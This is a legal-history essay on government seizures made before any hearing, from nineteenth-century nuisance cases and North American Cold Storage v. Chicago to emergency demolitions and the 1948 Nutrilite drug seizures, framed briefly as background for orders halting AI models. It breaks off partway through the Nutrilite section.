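# Public-health seizures without a prior hearing: spoiled food, misbranded drugs and the halting of AI models

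## Acting first and hearing the owner later: the legal background

American law sometimes allows officials to seize or destroy private property first and hear the owner's objections afterward. The classic examples come from public health and include rotten meat, infected clothing and diseased animals. A hearing before the seizure protects the owner against official mistakes, because the owner can show that the meat is sound or the animal healthy before it is taken or destroyed. But a hearing takes time, and meanwhile people may eat the meat or the animal may infect a herd.

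Due process is the constitutional rule that government may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing before the government acts. The Fifth Amendment applies this rule to the federal government, and the Fourteenth applies it to states and cities. The rule can conflict with the police power, a state's general power to protect health, safety and welfare. States have used the police power to require vaccination, ban wooden buildings in cities and pull down houses in the path of a fire. A legislature can also use it to declare something a nuisance, meaning a thing or activity that harms the public and that officials may lawfully stop or remove.

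In law, summary action is action that officials take against a person or property before any hearing. It usually starts from an ex parte finding, which officials make without hearing the affected party. A later hearing takes place after officials have seized, destroyed or shut down the property, and is often a lawsuit for damages in which a court decides whether the officials had their facts right.

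The same conflict between delay and error arises with a halt order, a government order to stop training, running or offering an AI model. Such an order might also cover the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes a model work and that can be copied. The precedents for acting before a hearing involve much older kinds of property. One of the two main precedents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), about poultry that city inspectors thought rotten. That decision relies on two earlier ones, about a horse in Massachusetts and fishing nets in New York.

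### Summary action at common law

The power to act before a hearing is older than any of these cases. *Summary Condemnation of Nuisances*, a March 1891 article in the *American Law Register*, traces it to the common law, the judge-made rules that American states adopted from England. Judges justified the power by necessity and compared it to destroying property to stop a spreading fire.

An 1888 Georgia case in the article shows why a city might act without a trial and what it risked by doing so. Officials in Americus were about to destroy a mill pond as a nuisance when a flood destroyed it. The state supreme court dismissed the owner's injunction against them because "the Almighty had already abated the nuisance." The court added that a city could not always wait for a long jury trial when a nuisance might threaten hundreds or thousands of lives. But a city that acted without a trial did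 so at its own risk, since the owner could sue afterward and the city would have to pay if a jury found that the pond had been harmless.

That warning rested on a principle that courts often repeated in the nineteenth century, that officials cannot make a thing a nuisance by calling it one. The U.S. Supreme Court had said so in 1871 in a case about a wharf in Milwaukee, reasoning that otherwise every house and business in the city would be at the mercy of local officials. In New York, a city inspector had to pay for forty-two hogs that had suffocated in railroad cars. The inspector had carried off the carcasses although they were not yet offensive or dangerous and the owner was ready to remove them himself.

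Courts also limited how much officials could destroy. In 1846 a Michigan court awarded damages for a brothel that the Detroit city council had demolished, because the nuisance was what the occupants did there, and they could do it elsewhere. Ten years earlier, a New York court had denied damages for a filthy, overcrowded tannery building that a health board pulled down during a cholera epidemic, because the evidence showed that only demolition would have removed the danger.

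Some courts would not reexamine the facts. In 1849 Georgia's supreme court treated the Savannah council as the sole judge of whether a man's rice growing endangered public health. He had at least appeared before the council and tried to prove that it did not. An owner with enough warning could ask a court for an injunction before officials acted, but judges generally refused one unless the owner's right was clear or money could not repair the harm. Most owners could therefore only sue for damages.

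### A horse killed in Massachusetts

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then on the highest court of Massachusetts and later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, gave the rule about peril its fullest defense in *Miller v. Horton* (1891). Two of the state's three commissioners on contagious animal diseases had signed an order declaring that Caleb Miller's horse had glanders, a contagious disease that can pass from horses to people. One commissioner testified that only he and a physician had examined the horse. The commissioners sent the order to the board of health in the town of Rehoboth, whose members had the horse killed. The board only carried out the order, although the U.S. Supreme Court described it in 1908 as the board's own. Miller sued the board members. The trial judge found that the horse had not had glanders but still ruled for the defendants.

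The case depended first on the wording of a state law of 1887. One section required the commissioners to have animals with glanders killed, without appraisal or payment to the owner. Another provided for appraisal and payment in other cases where the owner was not at fault. The question was whether the power to kill without payment covered any horse that the commissioners believed to be infected, or only a horse that really was.

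Holmes and the majority chose the narrower reading. Holmes conceded that few people would carry out such orders if they had to pay for the commissioners' mistakes. But he thought the lack of compensation supported the owner just as strongly, because a legislature that expected healthy horses to be killed would have had every reason to provide payment for them. The commissioners' authority therefore depended on the horse actually having the disease. This horse did not have it, so their order gave the board members no defense.

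He then explained why the wider reading would have raised grave constitutional questions. He accepted that no jury could sit before the killing of an animal that might spread disease, and he assumed that the legislature could dispense with a prior hearing. But he did not think the owner therefore had to bear the loss without ever being heard. The legislature could promise payment for property that turned out to be harmless, and let the owner prove it was harmless when claiming the money. Massachusetts already did something like this for houses that fire officials pulled down to stop a blaze. Or the legislature could leave those who destroyed the property to act "at their peril," in which case the owner got a hearing by suing them.

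The hardest argument against this came from an earlier Massachusetts case, in which the court had let Boston's board of health require all imported rags to be disinfected at the owners' expense, with no right to show that a particular bale was clean. The argument was that if the state could put that burden on every owner, it could surely take the milder step of burdening only those whose property a board judged to be infected. Holmes answered that the legislature may choose where to draw the line, but an owner may always contest which side of it his property falls on. He can argue that his rags were not imported if the rule covers imported rags, or that they were not infected if it covers infected ones. He keeps his right to a hearing under the narrower rule even if a broader one would have covered him anyway.

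This answer matters beyond rags and horses because the wording of a rule determines what an owner can dispute later. A rule that covers a broad category leaves the owner little to dispute, but it also covers a lot of harmless property. Limiting the rule to dangerous things spares that property, but officials then have to identify correctly which things are dangerous.

Holmes also rejected the idea that the owner should bear the loss from an official's honest mistake for the sake of public safety. He wrote that self-protection requires only what is actually necessary, not everything officials reasonably believe to be necessary. When an officer kills a healthy horse for fear of disease, the public takes it "as truly as if it were seized to drag an artillery wagon."

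Devens dissented, joined by Charles Allen and Knowlton. He compared the board members to an officer who serves a court's warrant and is not liable even if the court issued it by mistake. The men from Rehoboth had likewise followed the order of a body with lawful power to decide. Devens thought the commissioners' finding should be final, at least as to the horse, because disease had to be dealt with quickly and no sensible person would serve as a commissioner or on a health board if every error of judgment could end in damages. He thought the rag case decided the question in the board members' favor. He would have let courts intervene only where an order was not really meant to protect public health.

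The dissent has a point about who paid. The owner sued the people who carried out the order, but they had not made the diagnosis and had a duty to carry out the commissioners' lawful regulations. A rule meant to make officials careful does less good when it falls on someone with no say in the decision. This is a reason to prefer the first of Holmes's two routes, payment from public funds, and the owner would still not have to bear the loss.

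The decision is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The court interpreted the 1887 law to avoid a constitutional conflict rather than striking it down. The constitution at issue was that of Massachusetts, which has its own guarantee of a jury trial. Holmes expressed doubt about whether actual necessity must always be the limit, but did not decide the question.

### Fishing nets destroyed in New York

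Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took up the federal question directly in *Lawton v. Steele* (1894). Steele, a state game and fish protector, had taken fifteen nets from Black River Bay and its shore and destroyed them. In certain waters near the shore of Lake Ontario, New York allowed only hook-and-line fishing and netting for bait. Another law declared any net set in violation of the fishing laws a public nuisance. Anyone could destroy such a net on the spot, game protectors had to do so, and nobody could sue for damages.

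The fishermen sued anyway, valuing their nets at $525, or $35 each. The jury awarded $216, or $14.40 each, and the trial court gave judgment for that sum because it held that the law deprived the owners of their property without due process. The New York appeal courts reversed. Judge Andrews of the state's highest court, whom *Summary Condemnation of Nuisances* quotes, called the case "very near the border line." He wrote that the legislature could not order the destruction of property as a punishment, because punishment requires a trial first. But he upheld the law because he considered destroying the nets a reasonable part of getting them out of the water.

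The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Henry Brown's opinion begins with a general test for the police power. The public as a whole must need the measure, and the means must be reasonably necessary and not unduly oppressive to individuals. Courts can review a legislature's judgment that it has met this test. Protecting fisheries easily met it. The harder question was whether the state could destroy property without any court proceeding.

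Brown's answer depended heavily on what the nets were worth. He put them at $15 apiece and observed that condemning one in court would cost much more, so the state would often give up enforcing the law. The nets were also hard to remove from the water undamaged. He compared them to the cards and dice of a gambling room, which nobody would expect a judge to condemn one by one. But he thought that letting a customs officer sell or destroy something as valuable as a smuggling ship would give the officer dangerous power, and that the owner could rightly complain of a denial of due process. Brown admitted that it was not easy to draw the line between the two cases.

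His second reason was that the owner could still go to court. An owner who had fished illegally with the net had no just complaint about losing it. Otherwise, he could recover the net from the officer or, if it was gone, sue for its value, and the officer would have to prove that the law justified his actions. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1908 that the ban on damages suits did not block such a claim, because the ban covered only nets that really were illegal.

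Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, joined by Stephen Field and David Brewer, who would later be the only dissenter in the Chicago poultry case. The vote was 5 to 3 because one seat was empty. Edward White joined the bench a week after the decision, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Justices of the Supreme Court During the Time of These Reports*. Fuller accepted that the state could stop the illegal fishing, but he saw no need to destroy the nets without a hearing, since removing and holding them would have stopped it just as well. He also thought the nets' low price made no difference, because allowing exceptions for property of small value would gradually weaken constitutional protection.

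Fuller's point about holding the nets is hard to answer on principle, and Brown answered it mostly on practical grounds, such as cost and damage in handling. A net can be stored in a shed without much damage. The case for immediate destruction would be stronger for something dangerous to store, and weaker for something officials can cheaply lock up and give back.

*Lawton* also differs from the Massachusetts case because nobody disputed the facts. The nets were the plaintiffs' own, and most of them were in the water, fishing, when Steele took them. The promise of a later suit helped to save the law, but these owners had no factual mistake to correct. Miller did, and the later hearing let him prove it, when a court found after the horse was dead that the commissioners had been wrong.

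### What officials may do and what they risk

Together, the two decisions allow officials to act on their own judgment, without first hearing the owner, when waiting would defeat the purpose of the law. The owner can sue afterward, and the officials must then prove that the property was what they took it for. If they can't, the owner is entitled to money for whatever they destroyed.

Letting officials act first but pay for their mistakes works best when the property is cheap and easy to value. An official who may have to pay for a horse has a reason to examine it carefully, and can probably afford to pay if he is wrong. An inspector who mistakenly sank a ship could not, so the owner would win in court but might never collect. Fear of that liability might also make the inspector hesitate even when the danger was real. Brown's exception for valuable property would avoid these problems by sending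 such cases to a judge first, but it does not help when the property is also an urgent danger.

Some legislatures were already making it harder for owners to recover damages. Under a New Jersey law of 1887, which *Summary Condemnation of Nuisances* reproduces, an owner could win damages from a health board only by showing both that the nuisance had not existed and that the board had lacked reasonable and probable cause to believe it did. Probable cause means reasonable grounds for believing a fact, which is less than proof. An owner who proved that the property was harmless could therefore still go unpaid if the board's mistake was reasonable. Holmes had called it a serious question whether a legislature could openly deny payment to the owners of healthy horses in this way. Later law nonetheless went much further in protecting officials, with consequences described under "When officials were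 wrong: Chilean grapes, spinach and tomatoes."

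## North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908): destroying poultry before any hearing

The North American Cold Storage Company sued while forty-seven barrels of poultry were still in its Chicago warehouse, whereas the owners of the Massachusetts horse and the New York fishing nets had sued after officials destroyed their property. The company asked a court to stop the city from destroying the poultry without a hearing, so the judges had to decide whether the Constitution requires a hearing first.

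### The demand for the poultry

The company stored food for other businesses for a fee. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of its complaint, it took in about $20,000 worth of goods a day, returned about as much, and usually held about $2 million worth. It received the barrels of poultry from a wholesale dealer on or about October 2, 1906. City health officials arrived on October 2, said the poultry was rotten or otherwise unfit to eat, and demanded the barrels so they could destroy them.

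Chicago's health officials relied on section 1161 of the city's 1905 municipal code. It covered almost any place where people kept perishable food, from market stalls to cold storage houses, but not private homes. Whoever was in charge had to keep the food wholesome. Health inspectors had a duty to enter these places at any time of day and "forthwith seize, condemn and destroy" any putrid, decayed, poisoned or infected food they found. The section did not provide for notice or a hearing.

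The company refused to hand over the forty-seven barrels of poultry, arguing that this part of the ordinance violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The officials then shut down the whole warehouse. They said nobody could move goods in or out until the company gave up the poultry, and threatened to arrest and imprison anyone who tried. The shutdown held up about $2 million worth of other people's food, which the officials had not claimed was unfit to eat.

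The company asked a federal court for an injunction against the city, its health officials and its policemen. It later added that the officials were threatening to destroy other food in the same way whenever they thought it unfit.

### A ruling without a trial

The city answered with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiff has no case even if the facts in its complaint are true. The judges therefore heard no testimony about the poultry. For the purposes of the motion, they had to accept the company's claim that the poultry was wholesome when it arrived and would stay so for three months. No court ever found that it was rotten, although nearly a century later the Tenth Circuit described it as "putrid poultry" in *Camuglia v. City of Albuquerque* (2006), a case about a restaurant.

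The U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued the trial-level decision, *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1907). Judge Kohlsaat dealt with the closure and the poultry separately. He wrote that no possible reading of section 1161 let officials stop the storage of food that everyone agreed was good. He therefore treated the closure as a private trespass, for which the company would have to sue in the state courts.

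The judge doubted that losing these barrels of poultry could do the company irreparable harm, which a plaintiff normally has to show to get an injunction. But repeated seizures might damage its reputation, so he considered the constitutional question and upheld the ordinance. He thought that requiring a full judicial hearing first would often prevent officers from acting while the public remained at risk. He found the case for summary action stronger than in *Lawton v. Steele*, because the fishing nets in that case were not dangerous in themselves. He dismissed the suit, formally because he thought his court had no jurisdiction.

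The U.S. Supreme Court decided the appeal on December 7, 1908. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that Kohlsaat did have jurisdiction, since the company had raised a real constitutional question, but agreed with him that the ordinance was valid. He wrote that closing the warehouse "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible," but did not rule on it because the company's lawyers had chosen not to press the point. They wanted a clear decision on whether a city may destroy food without a prior hearing, and told the Court that this was the only question in the case.

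The remark about the closure therefore does not bind later courts, and it may be narrower than it sounds. Kohlsaat had objected that section 1161 gave the officials no power to close the warehouse, which is different from saying that no law could. Peckham added no reason of his own. A law that expressly allowed officials to close a business would raise a separate question, which later came up in the Albuquerque restaurant case.

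The Court decided that a city may have an ordinance like section 1161. It did not decide whether the inspectors were right about these barrels or had behaved properly. Neither opinion mentions what became of the poultry. The company estimated that it would keep for three months, and the decision came twenty-six months after the officials first demanded it.

### Peckham's reasoning

The company accepted that the state could regulate food and that officials could destroy putrid food after giving the owner notice and a hearing. The two sides disagreed only about when the hearing had to take place.

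Peckham reasoned that the state has a right and a duty to protect people's lives and health, and that people who eat bad food may fall ill or die. Unfit food kept for sale is therefore a nuisance "of the most dangerous kind," and officials may destroy it at once. But this power depends on the food actually being unfit. Holmes had reasoned the same way about the horse in *Miller v. Horton*, which Peckham cited as the same in principle.

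The inspectors had made their finding without hearing the owner, so it was "not in any way binding" on him. He could sue those who destroyed his food, and they would be liable, even for an honest mistake, unless a jury found that it had been unwholesome.

Peckham supported this with a New York case in which the Yonkers board of health had ordered the removal of dams on the Nepperhan River. The state's highest court upheld the laws behind the order, although they provided for no hearing, because the board's decision was not final and a court could review it later. If the decision had been final, the court said, people's property would have been at the mercy of temporary officeholders who were often uneducated and generally unfit to act as judges.

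An owner could also get this later hearing as a defendant. In a Massachusetts case that Peckham cited, the city of Salem drained ponds that its board of health considered a nuisance, then sued a railroad for the cost. The board had not heard the railroad, so the railroad could dispute everything the board had found.

The remaining question was whether the owner was entitled to a hearing before unfit food was destroyed. Peckham wrote that this was largely for the legislature to decide. If the emergency was one that would "fairly appeal to the reasonable discretion of the legislature," courts would not review its decision. Since the owner could sue later and the officials would then have to prove their case, he concluded that the ordinance did not deny due process.

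On this view, lawmakers decide in advance whether a type of danger is urgent enough to act on without a hearing, and a jury decides afterward whether the particular food was bad. Nobody has to decide whether the city needed to act on that food before a hearing. Suppose the poultry was rotten but could safely have stayed in the freezer for another week while the city held a hearing. The owner would lose on both questions even though the city had no need to hurry. The company raised this problem in its first objection.

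### Was there an emergency in a freezer?

The company argued that the city had plenty of time to hold a hearing before destroying the poultry, because it would stay in the same condition for three months in cold storage.

Peckham asked what would happen to the food until a hearing was over and, if it stayed with the company, how the city could be sure that nobody would remove it. A hearing might drag on indefinitely, and the city would probably have to post a guard, which would cost money and might not work.

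These worries were reasonable, because the warehouse sent out about $20,000 worth of goods every day and had agreed to return the poultry to the dealer on demand. Once the dealer had sold it, inspectors would have had little hope of finding it.

But the city's own conduct undercuts the answer. Its officials had just stopped every delivery into and out of the building by threatening to arrest people. If they could hold up $2 million worth of food, they could surely have held on to forty-seven barrels, either by sealing them or by moving them to another cold store at the owner's expense. Peckham also gave no reason why the hearing had to be long. The Tenth Circuit recounted a much quicker one in an earlier case of its own, where the danger was more urgent than frozen poultry. Two blue foxes at a petting zoo had scratched a child, and officials needed to kill them to test for rabies. They impounded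 the foxes without notice, held a hearing the next morning and killed them afterward.

A better defense of Peckham's conclusion is that section 1161 covered much more than freezers. An inspector who finds rotten fish on a market stall in July cannot leave it there for a week, and a city may reasonably prefer one rule for all the food its inspectors find. This explains why the Court upheld the ordinance as a whole, but not why the city needed to destroy this poultry at once.

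Chief Justice Fuller had made the same objection about the nets in *Lawton*. The Chicago facts strengthen both sides of that argument, because bad food, unlike a net, can kill people, but a freezer keeps food preserved and off the market.

### The evidence goes with the food

The company's second objection was that the right to sue afterward, on which *Lawton* had partly relied, could not work for food. The company argued that destroying the poultry would destroy all the evidence of its condition, so the owner could never prove that it had been good.

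Peckham did not answer the objection directly. He came closest when he said that the owner was "amply protected" because the officials would have to prove in the later suit that the food fell within the ordinance. This meets part of the objection. If neither side can show what state the poultry was in, the officials lose because they have the burden of proof, so in theory an inspector who destroys the evidence weakens his own defense.

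In practice, the inspector can still tell the jury what he saw and smelled, and the jury may well believe him. To contradict him, the owner needs a witness who also examined the food. The storage company could have found one, since it had the poultry and knew about the dispute. The dealer was in a worse position because section 1161 did not require the city to tell him before it destroyed his goods. Keeping a sample would have been easy and would have solved much of the problem, but neither the ordinance nor the Court required it.

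The earlier cases do not settle how hard it is to prove a case after the property has been destroyed. Miller proved his after the horse was dead, but the fishermen in *Lawton* had no disputed facts to prove. Peckham relied on both cases without asking whether a jury could learn as much about poultry after it was destroyed.

### Food that was worth something as waste

The company's third objection was that decayed food still has value for uses other than eating, so the Constitution should protect it like any other property. Peckham answered that any small value left in the food was incidental and did not prevent the city from destroying food "plainly kept to be sold at some time as food."

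This was the weakest of the three objections, and the company had undercut it by describing the poultry in its complaint as wholesome for human food. It could hardly then suggest that the dealer was keeping the poultry for some other use. Peckham's answer depends, though, on the harmless uses being worth little. It would be less convincing for property with many uses, if only one was dangerous and the lawful ones were worth a great deal.

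Justice David Brewer dissented without an opinion. He had joined Fuller's dissent in *Lawton* and may have dissented here for the same reasons.

### Judging a claimed emergency

Under section 1161, inspectors had to decide only whether food was bad. The laws in more recent cases often let officials skip the usual procedure if they find that the particular case is an emergency. Owners can therefore accept the law but argue that the official misused it, an argument the poultry company did not have.

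Two Supreme Court decisions from 1981 frame this argument. In *Parratt v. Taylor*, the Court held that a later hearing can be enough if the state has to act quickly or cannot practically provide one first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association*, the Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors order a surface coal mine to stop work immediately. It considered whether the procedure was capable of giving mine owners due process, not whether inspectors had been right to issue any particular order. It added that a pattern of abuse by the agency might change the answer.

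The federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how closely to examine an official's claim that there was no time for a hearing. The Albuquerque restaurant case is the most permissive.

### A restaurant closed for a day

Rick Camuglia owned Paisano's, a restaurant in Albuquerque. On February 19, 2003, a city inspector, Guy Worthington, cited the restaurant for several violations, including cockroaches. Camuglia promised to deal with the insects immediately and invited Worthington to come back the next morning.

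Worthington returned to find an exterminator spraying a pesticide that is approved for restaurants but can harm people. The label's instructions were to cover or remove food, cover or wash surfaces, and keep the room closed for at least an hour. Worthington swore that the back door was wide open, that people were walking in and out, and that nobody had covered the food or the tables. But the exterminator testified that he had seen no exposed food and nobody else in the building until Worthington came in, and that the staff knew to stay away and wash everything afterward.

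Worthington called his supervisor, and they agreed to suspend the restaurant's permit. The city sent his report to the local media, as it routinely did, and reporters came to the restaurant that day. Paisano's reopened the next day, after Worthington had checked that the staff had thrown out any exposed food and cleaned the kitchen surfaces.

The city's ordinance let an inspector close a restaurant without warning if he found an imminent health hazard, or other conditions that "in his judgment" were a substantial hazard. The owner then had five working days to ask for a hearing, and the city had to hold it within five working days of the request. Camuglia accepted that this procedure was constitutional, but argued that he should have had a hearing before the closure because there had been no real hazard.

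The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Mexico and five other states, rejected this argument. Camuglia was in effect arguing that officials may postpone a hearing only when they turn out to be right, which is when the owner needs one least. A hearing is meant to find out whether they are right, so its timing cannot depend on the answer. The court quoted Peckham at length and held that the dispute about what Worthington had seen was irrelevant, because in public-health matters the city could close the restaurant first and establish the facts later.

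Camuglia also argued that the closure was arbitrary. He had to show that Worthington's conduct would shock the conscience of a federal judge, and a one-day closure that two officials had discussed beforehand fell far short of that standard. The inspector and the city both won without a trial.

The court's logic is hard to fault, but it leaves a dishonest official with little to fear from this kind of claim. The judges took Camuglia to be suggesting that Worthington might have been wrong on purpose. Under their reasoning, even deliberate error would not have entitled Camuglia to an earlier hearing. He would have had to show conduct that shocked the court's conscience or look for a remedy elsewhere, and the judges said only that he "may have" one.

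The case also bears out the poultry company's prediction about evidence. A state inspector came the day after the closure, when the exposed food was gone. He took three swabs and found pesticide on an electric box in the kitchen and on a light fixture near the salad area, but none on the specials board in the dining room. He did not test the places he was told the staff had cleaned, including the food preparation areas. His results could not show how much pesticide had been there when Worthington closed the restaurant.

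### Two buildings demolished in Middletown

In *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999), the Second Circuit took a middle position. On the afternoon of September 1, 1994, a car crashed into the ground-floor bar of a three-story brick building in Middletown, New York, and knocked out the front iron supports. The first police officer to arrive heard the building creaking and saw the brick wall begin to separate. By the time Alfred Fusco, the city's commissioner of public works, got there, the building had cracks an inch wide. City officials worried that the front wall would fall into the street or onto power lines, and that closing the street would slow access to a hospital and a firehouse. They began demolishing the building within two hours of the crash.

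The next day they decided that the wall it shared with the building next door was no longer safe. The owner, Stephen Catanzaro, said he could not afford the repairs and signed a consent form for the second demolition. He later claimed the city had forced him to sign. Together the buildings had contained a deli, the bar and eight low-income apartments.

Catanzaro sued and hired an engineer, who saw only photographs of the damage. The engineer concluded that the crash had damaged the facade but not the structure, and that workers could have replaced the fallen columns. He pointed out that Fusco had not checked the floor joists or made any calculations. Catanzaro said that the mayor had promised to show him "what instant urban renewal is all about," which he took as a sign that the emergency was an excuse to get rid of cheap housing.

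In 1998 the Second Circuit ruled for the owners and sent the case back to the trial court. It followed its earlier decision that a court must first establish whether quick action was necessary. The city asked for a rehearing. A new judge replaced one of the three, who had fallen gravely ill, and the panel reversed itself.

The new ruling set a test that other courts have since used. An official needs "competent evidence" that allows him to reasonably believe there is an emergency, or that a prior hearing would be impractical. If he has it, skipping the hearing is unconstitutional only when the decision was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The Second Circuit ruled for the city even assuming that Catanzaro's engineer was right that the building was sound, because the visible damage was enough for a reasonable person to fear a collapse. The mayor's remark did not matter, because Fusco had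 made the decision and nothing showed that the mayor had influenced him.

The judges gave two practical reasons for deferring to officials. If every honest mistake violated the Constitution, officials would hesitate to act and leave the public exposed to the danger. They might also feel they had to hold a hearing to decide whether there was time for a hearing.

This test is stricter on officials than the Tenth Circuit's approach. Catanzaro could have won if Fusco had known that the building was safe or had ordered the demolition with no evidence. But the test is more lenient than the one Peckham described in 1908. A reasonable belief was enough to protect the officials in *Catanzaro*, while Peckham expected officials sued over destroyed food to prove that the food was bad, even if they had reasonably believed it was.

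The two positions are compatible only because they concern different claims. Peckham was describing an ordinary suit for the value of the property, which depends on whether the officials were right. Catanzaro's constitutional claim depended on whether he should have had a hearing first. He lost that claim, but the court noted that he did not dispute the adequacy of his remaining remedies. Allowing officials a margin for error on the constitutional claim is therefore fair only if the owner has another remedy. The Third Circuit's *Elsmere Park Club, L.P. v. Town of Elsmere* (2008) separately required that, even in a real emergency, the owner have some meaningful way to challenge the decision afterward.

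That case shows how much imperfection the *Catanzaro* test allows. In October 2002 an inspector in Elsmere, Delaware, smelled mold at a complex of thirty-nine apartment buildings. He and a state health official opened two sealed basements and found mold, leaks and raw sewage. The state's chief toxicologist advised that spores were probably spreading to the apartments above. Within nine days of the first inspection, the town had condemned thirty-eight of the buildings.

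The officials had apparently not inspected a single occupied apartment, and there was no evidence that any resident had complained of illness from mold. The trial court found that the town had not shown an emergency. The Third Circuit was also troubled by the gaps in the investigation, but thought the visible mold and the advice of state experts justified acting at once. The owner had started an appeal within the town government but abandoned it, so it could not complain about the lack of a later remedy either. It had sold the complex at what the court called a fire-sale price.

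### When officials had time to wait

Owners do better in court when officials were slow to act. The decision that the Second Circuit followed in 1998 was its own *Burtnieks v. City of New York* (1983). On January 8, 1981, city inspectors noticed that the front of Elvira Burtnieks's five-story Manhattan building had a bulge and a crack, which they believed was about three inches wide. The city started proceedings to have the building declared unsafe and hired a demolition company, but did not formally notify her. She heard about the plan in March from a plumber who lived nearby.

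She objected to several officials and hired an architect and an engineer, who reported that the crack was only two inches wide and easy to repair. The city demolished the building anyway in late March. The Second Circuit could not see how a hearing would have endangered anyone, since the city had already waited about three months. It said the trial court should not have ruled for the city without resolving the factual dispute over whether there had been an emergency. The court cited the Chicago poultry case as an example of justified summary action, but did not think it covered a city that had waited so long.

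The delay also let Burtnieks's experts examine the property while it was still standing, an opportunity that neither Catanzaro nor Camuglia had. An owner who learns of the danger early can collect evidence for the later lawsuit even if officials refuse to listen. This is a reason to require notice even when there is no time for a hearing.

Such cases remained winnable after *Catanzaro*, as the Second Circuit confirmed in *Levin, Vodka Properties LLC v. City of Buffalo* (June 2026). Buffalo had demolished a vacant residential building in September 2019, saying it was structurally unsound and a site of drug use. The city had received at least seven complaints about vagrants and drugs there since 2015. In August 2019 someone died of an overdose on the property, and investigators later found a used needle.

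The court repeated that judges should defer to officials and avoid hindsight. But about a month had passed between the death and the demolition, and a hearing about the property was only three weeks away. The commissioner who ordered the demolition testified that he would have waited for the hearing if he had known about it. There was no evidence that the city had considered milder ways to keep people safe until the hearing, and the evidence about the risk of collapse was conflicting. The Second Circuit therefore sent the case back for a trial on whether the commissioner had abused his discretion. At that stage, it also denied him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The inspectors who had only reported to him kept their immunity.

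The questions the court asked in *Levin* would have helped the poultry company. It could have argued that its freezer gave the city three months to act, and that sealing the barrels was a milder way to protect the public. However, it could not have accused officials of delay, because they demanded the poultry on the day the dispute began. The ordinance also did not make summary destruction depend on an emergency, and an owner can dispute an official's claim of urgency only where the law requires the official to make one.

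## The Nutrilite seizures of 1948: what the agency did and what the trial court found

The federal law used to seize Nutrilite, a vitamin supplement, did not require officials to claim an emergency either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected only to a sales booklet, and nobody had called the product harmful. The agency had the goods seized in one town after another before any court had decided whether the booklet misled people.

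Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the government seized goods by filing a libel for condemnation, a federal court suit against the goods themselves, which the owner could appear to defend. One ground was misbranding, meaning that the labeling was false, misleading or otherwise unlawful. The government could normally bring only one such suit at a time over the same alleged misbranding. But the Act allowed multiple seizures, in different places and before any court had ruled, if the Administrator of the Federal Security Agency, which then included the FDA, had probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous to health, or that its labeling was fraudulent or was materially misleading "to the injury or damage of the purchaser or consumer." He could decide this without a hearing.

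Most of what we know about how officials used this power comes from *Mytinger & Casselberry v. Ewing* (1949), in which three judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made forty-three findings of fact. They sided with the company on almost everything. The findings that rest on the officials' own admissions and documents deserve more weight than the judges' opinion of the booklet.

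### A supplement and its booklet

Nutrilite, on sale since about 1933, combined vitamins and minerals with extracts of alfalfa, parsley and watercress. Mytinger & Casselberry, a company in Long Beach, California, had been its only national distributor since 1945 and sold it through more than 5,000 local distributors, who dealt directly with customers. The package label complied with the law, but the agency objected to a booklet called "How to Get Well and Stay Well," which played a part in about 40 percent of first sales.

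The version of the booklet in use in 1947 understandably worried the FDA. It claimed that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" about fifty common ailments, according to a Supreme Court footnote reprinted in the National Library of Medicine's *Suit for injunction to restrain prosecution of pending seizures*. The list included high and low blood pressure, asthma, deafness, irregular heartbeat and lack of ambition. A few, such as rickets and night blindness, can result from a lack of vitamins. But someone with an irregular heartbeat who believed the booklet might have put off seeing a doctor.

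In June 1947 the FDA called the company to a hearing, a step the Act provided for before criminal charges. The FDA stated in its notice that the hearing did not concern seizures. At the hearing in July, the FDA's representative did not identify the passages he objected to, but the company's lawyer thought he understood and promised a revision. William Casselberry, the company's president, did most of the rewriting over about five months and tried out drafts on the lawyer, Nutrilite's chemist and some neighbors.

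The new edition, published in January 1948, had 58 pages. The direct claims of cures were gone, but twelve pages of case histories described people whom Nutrilite had relieved of conditions including diabetes and "feeblemindedness." FDA agents began questioning distributors and customers. When the company asked why, the head of the agency's Los Angeles office called the inquiry routine and mentioned no objection to the booklet. The company asked him to point out any problems so it could comply.

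On September 15, 1948, a grand jury in Los Angeles secretly indicted Casselberry and his partner, Lee Mytinger, over the old version. The judge later told the parties that a trial would waste government money, since the company had stopped using that version. By the end of September, the FDA had also acted against the new one.

### Four officials and three editions

Charles Crawford, the FDA's associate commissioner, approved the first seizure on September 28, 1948. He objected to the case histories on pages 37 to 58 of the booklet and had not read the first 36 pages. Two days later he made an ex parte finding that the booklet was materially misleading and approved multiple seizures. The government admitted that he still had not read all of it by late January 1949. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that he had no evidence that Nutrilite or the booklet had harmed anyone,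 or that any customer had complained. He did not send his decision to the company, which learned of it only when the government filed a copy in court on January 17.

The first seizure took place in Belleville, New Jersey, on October 6. The company received the court papers on October 11 and learned for the first time which pages the FDA objected to. The same day, it telegraphed its top agents to have those pages cut from every copy "with sharp knife," sealed and left with a third party until a court ruled. Its lawyer wrote to the FDA the next day that the pages were out of use and that a letter from the agency would have achieved this without a lawsuit.

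The FDA did not answer. More seizures followed in New York City on October 19 and in Buffalo on October 28. In November the company asked the government to try the three cases together in Los Angeles, near its headquarters. The government offered only San Francisco or Phoenix, and said it had already approved more seizures. The next came on December 1 in Hastings, Nebraska.

Distributors had meanwhile kept using the remaining 36 pages, which warned of the dangers of illness, told how Nutrilite was discovered and recommended the booklet to people who wanted to get well and stay well. On December 2 George Larrick, an assistant commissioner, found these pages materially misleading too. The judges criticized Larrick for condemning pages that Crawford had in front of him in September and did not object to. But they also criticized Crawford for not reading those pages, so his failure to object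 is poor evidence that the pages were harmless.

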